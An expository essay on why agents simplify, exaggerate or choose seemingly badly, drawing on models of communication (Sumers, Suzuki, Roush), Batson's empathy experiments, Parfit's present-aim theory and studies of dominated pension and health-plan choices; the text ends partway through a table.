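Suppose she sends the category as a series of binary digits. The first digit gives the half of the range that the level is in, the second gives the half of that half, and so on. If the tank is 0.7 full, two digits narrow the level to between 0.5 and 0.75, so he acts as if it were 0.625, the midpoint. Each digit also takes up some of his attention, which is as bad for him as a loss of 0.01.

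| Digits | Categories | Expected loss from error | Cost of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.031 |

She should send two digits. A third digit would reduce his expected loss from error by only 0.004 while taking up 0.01 of attention.

The best number of digits depends on how much each digit reduces his payoff and how serious his errors are. She should send at least three if the reduction is less than about 0.004 per digit, and at most one if it is more than about 0.016. If his errors were ten times as serious and the reduction were still 0.01 per digit, three would be best.

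Equal categories are also not always the most useful. Suppose the colleague only has to decide whether to order more water, which he should do if the tank is less than 70% full. A single digit indicating whether the level is above or below 70% would then be enough for him to decide correctly every time. The same digit would be much less useful if he later had to decide whether the tank held enough water to put out a fire.

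### A simple rule or an exact one

Detail can also make a message harder to understand. Suppose the ranger can teach walkers either of two rules for judging whether the path is safe. The simple rule gives the right answer 90% of the time, and everyone understands it. The exact rule always gives the right answer to those who understand it, but those who don't are right only half the time. If a walker understands the exact rule with probability p, the chance that it leads him to the right answer is

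p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p

The exact rule produces the right answer more than 90% of the time only if walkers have more than an 80% chance of understanding it. If they have a 70% chance, it produces the right answer 85% of the time, so the ranger should teach the simple rule, although she knows it is wrong in one case in ten.

This is an average over different people. The simple rule raises the success rate from 50% to 90% for walkers who would have misunderstood the exact rule, but lowers it from 100% to 90% for those who would have understood it. The ranger would do better still if she could tell the two groups apart and teach the exact rule only to those who would understand it. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the simple rule fails mainly on the most dangerous days, she may have to teach everyone the exact rule anyway.

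In *Keeping It Simple*, the economists Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) tested a similar choice with a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends to very small businesses. They randomly assigned 1,193 of the bank's clients to a standard accounting course, a simpler course or neither. The standard course covered double-entry accounting, working capital and investment decisions. The simpler one taught rules of thumb. One rule was to keep business and household money in separate drawers and write an IOU for any money moved between them. At the end of the month, owners could count what was in the business drawer to find their profit.

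This is less accurate than proper accounts. An owner who buys a lot of stock on the last day of the month will find little money in the drawer, even if business has been good. But clients given a place on the simpler course became around 10 percentage points more likely to keep accounts, calculate their monthly revenue and separate business from household records. They also made fewer errors when reporting their sales and profits. Drexler and colleagues found no significant improvements in these practices from the standard course.

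The difference between the two courses in these practices was not statistically significant across all clients, but it was among those who had less skill or managed their money poorly to begin with. This fits the calculation about the ranger, since these clients were presumably the least likely to follow the standard course. Some clients on both courses received extra practice, but this made no significant difference, so the simpler course probably worked better because it was simple rather than because it left more time for repetition. Clients on the simpler course also reported higher revenues, especially in bad weeks, though Drexler and colleagues caution that some of this could reflect better records rather than higher sales.

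### Three kinds of speaker

In these two cases the speaker chooses how precise to be, but a more general model also allows her to say things that are plainly false. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, the cognitive scientists Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) introduce such a model with the example of a man about to step into a busy street, whose friend has time for one short remark. If she only wanted to make his beliefs more accurate, mentioning a passing cloud would do as well as mentioning an oncoming car. If she wanted him to take one particular action, she could tell him to cross after the next car. She could also tell him to look both ways, which would help him choose well for himself, both here and at other streets.

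Sumers and colleagues compared these approaches in a simple game. There are nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. An object's value is the value of its colour plus that of its shape. Green is worth 2, blue is worth −2 and a circle is worth 1, so a green circle is worth 3 and a blue circle −1. The speaker knows all these values, but the listener doesn't. The listener has to pick one of three objects, and the speaker can first send one message giving a value for one colour or shape. The message can be false, but the listener always believes it.

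The listener usually picks the object it expects to be most valuable, but sometimes makes a mistake. Its probability of choosing object a from the available set A after hearing message u is

π(a | u, A) ∝ exp(3 × R_L(a, u))

where R_L(a, u) is the value that the listener expects from the object, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The three speakers score a possible message in different ways:

- Belief speaker: U(u) = log P_L(w | u), where w is the true set of values and P_L(w | u) is the probability that the listener gives to it after the message.
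- Action speaker: U(u) = log π(a* | u, A), where a* is the most valuable object available.
- Combined speaker: U(u) = Σ π(a | u, A) × R(a, w), where R(a, w) is the true value of an object and the sum runs over all the available objects.

The belief speaker therefore maximises epistemic utility. It never sends a false message, because that would lead the listener to rule out the truth. The combined speaker maximises decision-theoretic utility, and the action speaker's utility depends only on whether the listener picks the best object. In the main simulations, each speaker usually sends a high-scoring message, but not always the highest-scoring one.

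Exaggeration can help in this game because the listener does not always choose the object it expects to be best. Suppose it has to choose between a green circle and two worse green objects of other shapes, and expects 0 from any colour or shape it has heard nothing about. Telling it that green is worth 2 would not help, since all three objects are green. If the speaker truthfully says that a circle is worth 1, the listener will pick the circle about 91% of the time. If the speaker says that a circle is worth 2, this rises to 99.5%. But if the listener still believes the exaggeration when it next has to choose between a blue circle and two better objects of other shapes, it will pick the blue circle 99.5% of the time, compared with 91% if it had heard the truth.

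In the first simulation, only one object had any value, as in many standard communication experiments, where the listener only has to identify the right object. All three speakers behaved the same way and told the truth. In the second simulation, Sumers and colleagues used the values described above and averaged the results over all 84 possible sets of three objects. They also measured how well the listener would do across all 84 sets if it kept the beliefs it formed from one message.

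| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Average value, immediate choice | Average value, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 49.9% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 33% | 77.2% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36% | 74.2% | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The action speaker told the truth only a third of the time. Its listener got more than twice as much value from the immediate choice as the belief speaker's listener, but did slightly worse across all the choices. The combined speaker's listener picked the best object a little less often than the action speaker's, but got more value on average, because the combined speaker also took into account how bad the other objects were. In one set, for example, it prioritized steering the listener away from a blue square over recommending the red circle, the best object.

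### Why a wider range of choices favours the truth

In a third simulation, Sumers and colleagues had the speakers choose a message as if all nine objects were available, and tested the listener on every set of three. The action speaker's share of true messages rose to 44% and the combined speaker's to 53%. Their listeners did much better across all the choices, with averages of 0.748 and 0.949.

The difference was larger when Sumers and colleagues made each speaker always send a message with the highest possible score. The combined speaker always sent the true message that green is worth 2, and its listener's average rose to 1.28. The action speaker's scores depended only on leading the listener to the green circle, the best of the nine objects. The true message that green is worth 2 and the false message that a circle is worth 2 both did this, so they scored equally. The action speaker's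 listener averaged 0.958, because the false message was a poor guide whenever there was no green circle to choose.

Accurate beliefs become more useful as the range of choices grows because a false belief is harmless only in some of them. Suppose someone believes an option is worth 2 when it is worth 1. She will choose wrongly whenever the best alternative is worth between 1 and 2. A speaker who can see the listener's alternatives can check that none of them falls in this range. If the listener will face a hundred other choices, some will probably include a best alternative that does. The ranger's rule about afternoons works well for a visitor staying for one day, but it could be dangerous for someone who moves to the area and one afternoon has to choose between the shore path and a cliff path in a storm.

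In the long run, a speaker who sends mostly false messages about relevant topics can be more useful to a listener than one who sends true messages regardless of relevance. In the second simulation, when the action speaker always sent a message with the highest score for the immediate choice, only 46% of its messages were true, but its listener averaged 0.690 across all the choices, compared with 0.539 for the belief speaker's listener. The belief speaker did poorly partly because it picks true messages at random, including ones about things that do not matter. The best results across the full range of choices came from messages that were both true and relevant.

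The game is a simplification in which each speaker sends only one message and the listener doesn't take into account why the speaker chose it. A person who suspected exaggeration might discount the message. The simulations involved no people, but later experiments have examined how people and language models balance truth and usefulness.

### Efficient languages that mislead some listeners

People in the same audience often understand a speaker differently. In *Communication frictions and equilibrium pragmatics*, the economist Suzuki (2025) shows that a language can be the most efficient one available to both speakers and listeners even though it misleads some listeners.

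In his example, a speaker wants to tell someone whether her friend Mike is a game theorist, a poet, both or neither. Both professions are uncommon. Longer descriptions take more effort for both the speaker and the listener. Most listeners know how speakers use the language, but some naive listeners consider only the literal meaning of what they hear and guess the most likely situation that fits it. The table shows two languages that the speaker could use.

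| Mike is | Language that misleads nobody | Shorter language |
|---|---|---|
| Both | "He is a game theorist and a poet" | "He is not a game theorist" |
| Only a game theorist | "He is a game theorist" | "He is a game theorist" |
| Only a poet | "He is a poet" | "He is a poet" |
| Neither | Silence | Silence |

In the first language, every listener understands the speaker correctly. A listener who hears that Mike is a poet can infer that he is not a game theorist, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. The second language saves a few words when Mike is both, by expressing this with a sentence that has no other use. Listeners who know this convention will understand the sentence, but naive ones will conclude that Mike is neither.

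Suppose that getting the right answer is worth 100 to each of them, and that describing Mike with two statements costs each of them 5 more than describing him with one. If the listener is naive with probability λ, the shorter language saves 5 when Mike is both, but loses 100λ on average. It is therefore more efficient if fewer than 5% of listeners are naive. In general, Suzuki proves that no efficient language misleads anyone if

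c(N) − c(1) < λv

where c(N) is the cost of the fullest possible description, c(1) is the cost of a single statement and v is the value of getting the right answer.

Suzuki explains why people would be unlikely to develop a language in which "he is not a game theorist" means that he is one. If speakers start with literal meanings, and speakers and listeners gradually improve their responses to each other, they arrive at a language in which the sentence keeps its literal meaning. Reaching the reversed language would require random changes and could take impractically long when there are many situations to describe.

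Everyday misunderstandings more often come from missing context. In *Endogenous Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, Suzuki (2023) considers a teacher explaining a complicated idea. A precise explanation is hard work, so if she thinks the student has followed the lecture so far, she gives a simplified one and relies on him to fill in the rest. If he hasn't followed it, he will misunderstand her.

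*Pragmatic Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, an earlier paper by Suzuki (2021), gives an example with two recruiters for a Japanese company that wants to hire doctors who speak English. One has read the applications and tells the other that Ken, an applicant, "has an MD". If they are at an American university, her colleague will assume that Ken also speaks English. In a small Japanese town, he will assume that Ken doesn't, since she would otherwise have mentioned such an unusual skill. In a third case, they see Ken in Japan but have met him before in the United States. She expects her colleague to remember this and says only that Ken has an MD. If he has forgotten, he will wrongly conclude that Ken doesn't speak English.

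Whether she should say more depends on how often he forgets. If a correct answer is worth 100 and using the extra words subtracts 5, she should leave them out when he forgets 3% of the time, and they will misunderstand each other 3% of the time. If he forgets 20% of the time, she should include them, and they will never misunderstand each other. A worse memory can therefore lead to fewer mistakes. Suzuki proves a more general version of this result, that the speaker's preferred efficient language causes no misunderstandings when the two sides share too little context.

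Some organisations reduce the risk by requiring explicit language. In aviation, for example, a pilot must state that there is an emergency, not just imply it by reporting low fuel. But Suzuki found that such rules can cause new misunderstandings when they require people to be more explicit than they naturally would be. A controller who relies on the rule might conclude that a pilot who reports low fuel without declaring an emergency can wait.

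### Consistency for the sake of an audience

Listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out partly by assuming that her beliefs fit together. In *Coherence, Truthfulness, and Efficiency in Communication*, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues that this gives speakers a reason to be consistent, because inconsistent beliefs can mislead other people. The usual reasons for consistency, such as avoiding exploitation, concern only the agent.

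Suppose a woman says that a visiting lecturer was prompt, but also believes that he has never been on time for anything. She has not lied, since she believes what she said. But listeners will assume that she doesn't hold the second belief, and will be surprised to find that she has written him a reference describing him as always late. Similarly, the philosopher David Lewis once noticed that he believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that the local railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If someone with these beliefs told a visitor to follow the railway because it was parallel to the street, the visitor might get lost.

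According to Roush, a speaker has a duty to take reasonable care that her words do not mislead people about what she believes. The duty covers only connections that are obvious and relevant to the conversation, since listeners are unlikely to draw any others, so it does not require perfect consistency. She can also avoid misleading people by staying silent or by warning them that she does not reason as they expect.

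Consistency is useful as well as considerate for a speaker who needs other people to act on her words. Unlike the threat of a money pump, this reason to be consistent does not depend on her meeting someone who wants to exploit her. It also limits how far she can simplify. If the ranger says that the path is never safe after lunch and visitors then see her walking along it at three o'clock, they may ignore both the rule and her other warnings.

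Roush also describes a case in which telling the truth may leave the listener with a false belief. A patient has tested positive for a rare disease. Suppose the disease affects one person in a thousand, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there would be about 50 false positives and one real case, so the patient has about a 2% chance of being ill. The doctor knows this, but she is sure he will take a positive result to mean he probably has the disease. A full explanation may confuse him, and a short one may make him suspicious. If she told him the test was negative, he would be more likely to form the right belief about his health, but she would be lying. Roush finds it unclear whether it is more truthful to report one's own belief or to say what is most likely to give the listener a true one.

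The reason for telling the truth in the third simulation also applies to this patient. The lie might help him that afternoon, but it would leave him with a false belief about the test, which could mislead him or another doctor when he next needs treatment.

### Simplification that serves the speaker

Sumers and colleagues assume that the speaker wants what is best for the listener, and Suzuki assumes that the speaker and listener both want the listener to choose correctly. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee assume neither. In their model, a self-interested speaker picks the message with the highest expected utility for itself, which may not be the message that helps the listener most.

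Even people who agree about the right choice may have different amounts at stake. If the teacher simplifies too much, she saves some effort, but the student fails the exam. Suzuki notes that when the right choice matters much more to the listener, the listener may want to announce in advance how he will interpret each message. This makes it harder for the speaker to save effort in ways that hurt the listener.

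Speakers and listeners who want different things may end up with a coarse language even if attention is unlimited. One main result of earlier models, according to Sobel's *Complexity versus conflict in communication* (2012), is that perfect communication is impossible when an informed speaker and an uninformed listener have conflicting interests. Sobel and Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that the most informative language the two sides can sustain has fewer distinct messages when their interests are further apart.

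Krieger used simulations to study how this might happen over time. In the model, the speaker's need is 0, ½ or 1, and at first there is a different word for each. The listener wants to respond with exactly the amount needed, but the speaker may want more, just as a chick may want slightly more food than it is best for its mother to give. Successful speakers and listeners have more offspring, who learn the language by imitation. When there was little or no conflict, the populations tended to keep all three words. With moderate conflict they tended to use two, and with severe conflict only one, which conveyed nothing.

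Speakers lost words by exaggerating. Those with a moderate need began to use the word for the greatest need, and listeners learned to give less when they heard it. Krieger compares this to words such as "very" and "so", which lose force through overuse until speakers find new ones. Well-meant exaggeration could have the same effect. If the ranger tells everyone that the sea comes in "in seconds", regular visitors will find out that it doesn't, and she will have no stronger words left for the day a sudden wave is coming.

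The number of categories a speaker uses therefore does not show why she uses so few. The woman at the water tank sends two digits to save her colleague's attention. A man selling a used car might describe it only as "good" or "poor" for the same reason, or because he doesn't want the buyer to know about three minor faults. It would help to see how he responds when a buyer with plenty of time asks for the full inspection report, since a seller who was only trying to keep things simple would hand it over.

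Well-meaning speakers can also be wrong about their listeners. The simple rule is better only for people who have less than an 80% chance of understanding the exact one. An expert who underestimates the public will give people the simple rule when they could have used the exact one, and she may never discover her mistake, because her listeners never get the chance to show that they would have understood.

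### Coming to believe the simple version

The speakers in Sumers and colleagues' simulations always know the true values, even when they say something false. Real speakers may find it harder to keep what they know separate from what they say. A ranger who has told visitors for twenty years that the path is never safe after lunch has repeated this rule far more often than she has thought about the tide tables behind it, and she may eventually stop checking them. Her need to appear consistent could make this more likely, since following the rule herself is easier than explaining to visitors why she doesn't. The same could happen to a teacher who gives the same simplified account every year, or to a philosopher who recommends a simple moral theory because people will remember it.

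The rule would then no longer be a simplification for her. She would miss many afternoon walks that a tide table would have shown to be safe, and she might pass the rule on to a new ranger as a fact. Her advice to visitors would sound the same as before, so an observer would have to watch what she did on her afternoons off to tell whether she still understood the tides.

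## The view that real agents have other aims or do not optimise

On most of the explanations so far, an agent who seems to choose badly is doing something sensible, such as protecting a useful motive, saving attention or helping a listener. Some sceptics deny that people's ultimate aim is their own future welfare, while others deny that people look for the best means to their aims, whatever those are. Either doubt could be right without the other.

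### Psychological egoism and Butler's reply

Psychological egoism is the view that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Egoists accept that people give to charity and sit up all night with sick friends, but claim that people do these things because they expect to feel good, avoid guilt or get something in return.

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is a hard case for the view that agents always pursue their own welfare. An egoist could say that he expected to feel guilty for the rest of his life if he held back, but he probably did not think death would be better for him than guilt. Egoists sometimes reply that he was doing what he wanted, since he must have wanted to save his friends more than anything else. This is true of any deliberate act, so it makes the theory trivial, and what he wanted was still his friends' survival rather than his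 own welfare.

The clergyman Joseph Butler gave the classic argument against egoism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He distinguished self-love, which is a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things such as food, esteem or another person's good. He argued that people are happy when they get the particular things they want, so someone who wanted only happiness would have nothing to be happy about. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later illustrated this with an imaginary man, Jones, who badly wants to be happy but has no interest in nature, art, sport or other people, which makes it hard to see how he could be happy.

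In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson found a gap in Butler's argument. Suppose a woman wants bread, eats it and enjoys it. Her enjoyment depends on an earlier desire for bread, as Butler said, but she may have wanted the bread only because she expected to enjoy it. In that case pleasure is still her ultimate aim. Some pleasures, such as the smell of roses from a neighbour's garden, also need no earlier desire. Butler's argument shows that people need desires for things other than happiness, but not that they want any of those things for their own sake.

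### Batson's experiments on empathy

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the question by experiment. Egoists can explain why people help someone whose suffering upsets them by saying that ending the suffering relieves the helpers' own discomfort. But leaving would relieve that discomfort too, and is often easier than helping. If people help only to feel better, they should help less when leaving is easy. If empathy makes them care about the other person for her own sake, they should help just as much, because leaving would not end her suffering.

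Batson and colleagues tested these predictions in 1981. In the first of two experiments, 44 women studying at the University of Kansas watched a videotape of an actress pretending to receive electric shocks. They believed they were watching a live broadcast of another student, Elaine. Elaine reacted badly to the first shocks and said she had been afraid of electricity since a childhood accident. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

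Half the participants knew they would have to watch only two of the ten rounds of shocks, so they could leave soon if they refused. The others would have to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each participant a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values either similar to the participant's own or very different.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 48 women a harmless pill and described a false side effect. Participants who expected the pill to make them uneasy attributed their distress to it and interpreted their remaining feelings as concern for Elaine. Those who expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive attributed their concern to the pill and noticed mainly distress. The table shows the percentage who offered to take Elaine's place.

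| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Elaine's values different | 18 | 64 |
| First experiment, Elaine's values similar | 91 | 82 |
| Second experiment, mainly distress | 33 | 75 |
| Second experiment, mainly empathy | 83 | 58 |

Participants with less empathy behaved as egoists would predict, and most refused to help when they could soon leave. Those with more empathy usually helped even then. Each group had only 11 or 12 women, so the drop from 83% to 58% in the last row is a difference of three people. The difference between the empathy groups in the first column is much larger, and it appeared in both experiments even though they induced empathy in different ways.

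### How egoists explain the results

Egoists can reply that participants who felt for Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her after they left the room, and may have helped in order to avoid that. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. Those with strong empathy still tended to help.

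Empathy might also make people expect to feel guiltier if they refuse to help. In experiments published in 1988, Batson and colleagues gave participants good excuses for refusing, such as that most other people had said no. The excuses reduced helping far more among participants with little empathy than among those with a lot. In another of these experiments, participants with strong empathy were about as pleased when somebody else relieved the person's need as when they did it themselves, which is odd if they wanted the satisfaction of having helped.

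Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed two further explanations. In 1987 they suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better. Later experiments produced mixed results. In 1997 they suggested that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person, so helping that person is not fully selfless. Batson disputed their evidence. Even if people do feel this way, that probably would not support egoism, because the shocks hurt Elaine and not the participant.

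Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that it had made several egoistic explanations less plausible but had not settled the dispute. That seems fair, since an egoist can always propose another private reward. However, each new proposal has to explain results that Batson's hypothesis predicted in advance.

None of this shows that concern for others is usually strong. When Batson and colleagues described the shocks as more painful in a 1983 study, even participants who reported mainly empathy tended not to help if they could easily leave. Egoism is false if people have even one ultimate aim besides their own welfare, but someone who assumed self-interest might still predict many of their choices.

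### The present-aim theory

Parfit contrasted the self-interest theory with the present-aim theory, which holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she cares about now. His reason for rejecting the self-interest theory does not depend on altruism.

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman can either put £3,000 into her pension or spend it on a trip to finish a book about the history of her village. She believes the pension would be better for her over her whole life. According to the self-interest theory, she should choose the pension, but according to the present-aim theory, she may have more reason to take the trip because the book matters more to her.

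Parfit distinguished three versions of the present-aim theory:

- Instrumental: she should do what would best fulfil her present desires, whatever they are.
- Deliberative: she should do what would best fulfil the desires she would have now if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly.
- Critical: the deliberative version, with the addition that some desires are irrational in themselves, and that reason may require others.

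He defended the critical version, which allows him to call the man who ignores future Tuesdays irrational while accepting that the woman can rationally care more about her book than her pension.

Parfit's main argument is that the self-interest theory tells a person to favour herself over other people but to be impartial between times in her own life, which exposes it to objections from both moralists and present-aim theorists. A self-interest theorist may ask a moralist, "Why should I give weight to other people's aims, when they are not mine?" But a present-aim theorist can ask him, "Why should I give weight now to aims that I don't have now?" Parfit argued that if reasons can depend on who a person is, they can also depend on when she is acting. Sidgwick had noticed the problem a century earlier, although he still regarded concern for one's whole future as rational.

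The natural reply is that the cases differ because the woman herself will be poor at seventy, whereas she will never feel a stranger's poverty.

### Caring less about one's later self

Parfit answered with his account of personal identity. He thought that what matters in a person's survival is largely psychological connectedness, through links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Connectedness comes in degrees. A woman of thirty has many such links to herself next week and probably far fewer to herself at seventy. Parfit argued that if these links are what matters, she can rationally care less about her later self to the extent that they are weaker.

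Parfit's argument lets a person care less about her future because she will have changed, not because it is distant. If she expected to change completely next month and then stay the same for forty years, the argument would let her care less about her life after the change, but not progressively less about each later decade.

Suppose a boy is deciding whether to start smoking. Smoking would give him benefits worth 4 now and cause him a harm of 10 in fifty years. Under the self-interest theory, he should not start. If he gives his later self half the weight he gives himself now, the harm counts for 5, so he still should not smoke. But at 30%, the harm counts for 3, and smoking would be the better choice by his own standards.

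Parfit used the example of a boy who hardly cares about his later suffering. He suggested that we should regard such great imprudence as morally wrong, even if it is not irrational. If the boy's later self is in some ways like another person, harming that later self is in some ways like harming another person.

Other philosophers think the boy is irrational. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons apply across time. If someone will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, she has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she currently wants to. In a 1989 reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard argued that a person has to regard herself as a single agent to act at all, since most of what she does, from making friends to pursuing a career, takes time. On this view, a person can't treat her later self as a stranger while carrying out plans that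 her later self must complete.

Korsgaard's argument works well for the woman writing a book, who needs her later self to finish it. It has less force for the boy, because he can smoke today without help from his sixty-five-year-old self. Nagel's argument also applies to the boy, but someone who doubts that future desires provide present reasons may not accept Nagel's principle.

A person who follows the present-aim theory can also end up worse off over time. Suppose that each day a man can either take a benefit of 2 for himself or leave a benefit of 3 for the next day, and that he gives tomorrow half the weight of today. Leaving the benefit is worth only 1.5 to him, so he takes the 2 every day. If he had always left the benefit, he would have received 3 instead of 2 on every day after the first. Parfit accepted that the present-aim theory can defeat itself over time, but pointed out that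 the self-interest theory does the same between people. In the exchange of parcels, two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. A defender of the self-interest theory who thinks that result harmless cannot easily object when the present-aim theory defeats itself over time.

Studies disagree on whether people actually care less about a less connected future self. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011) had graduating students read that graduation would change their identity either a great deal or very little. Those told to expect a great change were more likely to choose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. However, Shane Frederick (2003) found that people's ratings of how similar they would be to their future selves did not predict how much they discounted future rewards. Parfit's argument may therefore describe an attitude that people can take without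 explaining why they usually neglect the future.

### What the ideal model can absorb

A defender of the ideal model can accept nearly all of this. Since utility can represent any preferences over outcomes, the participant who takes Elaine's shocks and the woman who spends her pension money on a book may both be maximising their own utility. Bostrom's thesis that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal fits well with this reply.

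The reply saves the model by giving up the claim that agents pursue their own welfare. When someone harms her own future, an observer can no longer infer that she gets some hidden benefit, because she may want something else. The reply also doesn't explain why people have the aims they do, or why a woman who plans her savings carefully at thirty wants to spend them at thirty-one. Theorists can assign her a different utility function each year, but then they can no longer predict next year's choices from this year's.

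### Salamon's argument that people are not strategic

The more radical sceptics think that people often do not optimise for any aim. Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) was a reply to a blogger who had wondered why intelligent people ignore large opportunities. The blogger's example was a man who wants above all to be a great comedian and decides to prepare by watching repeats of an old Garfield cartoon. Salamon thought such behaviour usually needs no hidden motive to explain it.

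Salamon compared the comedian to an eight-year-old who takes a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose that he secretly wants to fail. In the same way, most ways of pursuing a goal are very ineffective, and she believed that neither evolution nor culture had pushed people strongly enough towards the few that work well.

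Salamon agreed that people have goals in a limited sense. They talk about their goals, look for activities that seem to fit them, and are sometimes pleased or disappointed by the results. The man, for example, watches a cartoon because it feels connected with comedy. But people do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, how they could tell if they had succeeded, or how others have done it. They also do not usually try several methods and put most of their effort into the best one.

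Salamon's explanation is partly that people can know something without being moved by it. Someone can know that a glass floor at the top of a tower is safe and still be afraid to step on it. Similarly, a person may understand that another method would serve their goal better without feeling motivated to use it. Salamon also guessed that only about 5% of people could recognise, when told, that habits like those on her list would be useful. She gave no evidence for that figure, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

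One of her examples is people who type for hours every day with two fingers and never try a typing course. Suppose such a woman types for two hours a day at 30 words a minute, and a 40-hour course would raise her speed to 45. She could then do the same work in 80 minutes, saving 40 minutes a day, and would recover the time spent on the course in 60 working days. If she expects to type for another twenty years, the effort of the course alone poorly explains why she doesn't take it.

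An observer can easily misjudge how well people type without formal training. Anna Feit, Daryl Weir and Antti Oulasvirta studied 30 typists in 2016 and found that those who had taught themselves, often using fewer fingers, were on average about as fast as those trained to touch-type. Some people who never take a typing course may therefore be missing little.

The comparison with a calculus test is also exaggerated. People find food, raise children and get to work on time, which they could not do if they picked their methods at random. They learn well from experience where results are quick and clear, as when someone takes a wrong turning and notices within minutes. Salamon's argument is more convincing for choices people make rarely or whose results they never see, such as which career to enter or how to study. The man watching cartoons, for example, will not find out how funny he would have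 become by performing every week.

### Old adaptations in new surroundings

Evolutionary psychologists give a related reason to doubt that behaviour serves an agent's present aims. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations rather than calculate how to maximise their reproductive success. Natural selection favoured responses that worked for an organism's ancestors, and the organism may keep producing them when they no longer work.

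For example, a greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck and rolls it back with her bill. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if someone removes the egg after she has started, she often completes the movement with nothing under her bill. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon, which usually leads them to the sea on a dark beach but may lead them to a car park on a beach with hotels.

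Human tastes can misfire in the same way. A liking for sugar would have helped people who seldom found ripe fruit, but it can damage the health of someone who lives near a supermarket. She eats a third doughnut because she likes sugar, not because she has worked out that eating it serves one of her aims.

Natural selection also favoured reproduction, not welfare as such, so an adaptation can work perfectly and still be bad for the person who has it. For example, anxiety that saved one ancestor in a thousand from a snake could have spread even if it made the other 999 less happy.

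A defender of the optimising view can answer that humans, unlike geese, use inherited desires as starting points and pursue them with ingenuity. People who like sweetness but want to stay thin invented artificial sweeteners, and people who want sex without children invented contraception. Neither invention makes sense as a blind, inherited response. This answer seems right about what people can do when they look for a solution, but it doesn't explain why they so often fail to look, or why knowing that a craving is outdated does so little to weaken it.

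### Employees who refuse free money

In examples like the comedian, we can doubt what the person wanted. There is much less doubt when someone chooses a dominated option, because an observer can tell that another option was better without knowing exactly how the person values the outcomes.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, found such options in American workplace pensions. Many employers add to an employee's pension in proportion to what she pays in, up to a limit. A young worker might reasonably choose not to contribute, because she may need her money before retirement and would pay a tax penalty to withdraw it. The economists therefore studied employees older than 59½, who could withdraw money for any reason without a penalty and were fully entitled to keep the employer's contributions. These employees could pay in, collect the employer's money and take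 their own out again.

Across the seven firms in the study, an average of 36% of these employees paid in too little to get the full employer contribution. They lost an average of $507 a year, or 1.6% of their pay.

Filling in the forms takes time, so leaving them undone is not strictly dominated once we count effort. But even if the forms took ten hours, the employee would earn about $50 for each hour in the first year, and more in later years for little further work. Choi and colleagues also tested whether employees failed to act because they didn't know what they were missing, using a survey that explained how much money they were losing. The survey raised contributions by 0.67% of income among those who completed it, but the increase was not statistically significant. This leaves room for a modest effect, but many employees did not act even after being told about the money.

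Friedman's argument about firms has little hold here, because an employee who loses $507 a year keeps her job and may never notice.

### Employees who overpay for health insurance

Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied a larger group in *Choose to Lose* (2017). An American firm let 23,894 employees choose from many health plans that differed only in the premium and in how much of their medical bills employees had to pay. Each plan had a deductible, the amount an employee pays before the insurance starts to contribute.

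Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $500 lower deductible and a $600 higher premium. An employee who chooses the lower deductible pays $600 more if she stays healthy and at least $100 more if she falls ill. No amount of caution can justify that choice, since she is worse off in both cases. Nearly all the lower-deductible plans at this firm were dominated in this way.

Most employees chose a dominated plan and overspent by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to do so, and most people did not switch to a better plan the following year.

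Bhargava and colleagues then gave people hypothetical choices to find out why. People still chose dominated plans when the menu was shorter and simpler, so the effort of comparing many plans was not the main reason. They tended to choose better when the researchers made the financial consequences clear, so most people who chose a dominated plan did not have an informed preference for a low deductible. The researchers concluded that employees chose dominated plans mainly because they did not understand how insurance works.

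Other firms also offer such plans. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimated that at roughly half of firms offering both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan, the high-deductible plan leaves employees better off financially across a wide range of medical needs. The expected saving was typically more than $500 a year.

### Whether the same people make both mistakes

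If people divided limited attention sensibly, some might study their pension carefully and neglect their health plan, while others did the reverse. Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, looked for this pattern at a large American public university between 2014 and 2017. The university had introduced a health plan with a low premium and a high deductible, and paid money into a savings account for anyone who chose it. The table compares this plan with the most generous plan in 2015, for an employee and spouse. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above.

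| | Most generous plan | High-deductible plan |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $2,904 | $360 |
| Deductible | $500 | $4,000 |
| Employer's payment into savings account | None | $1,500 |
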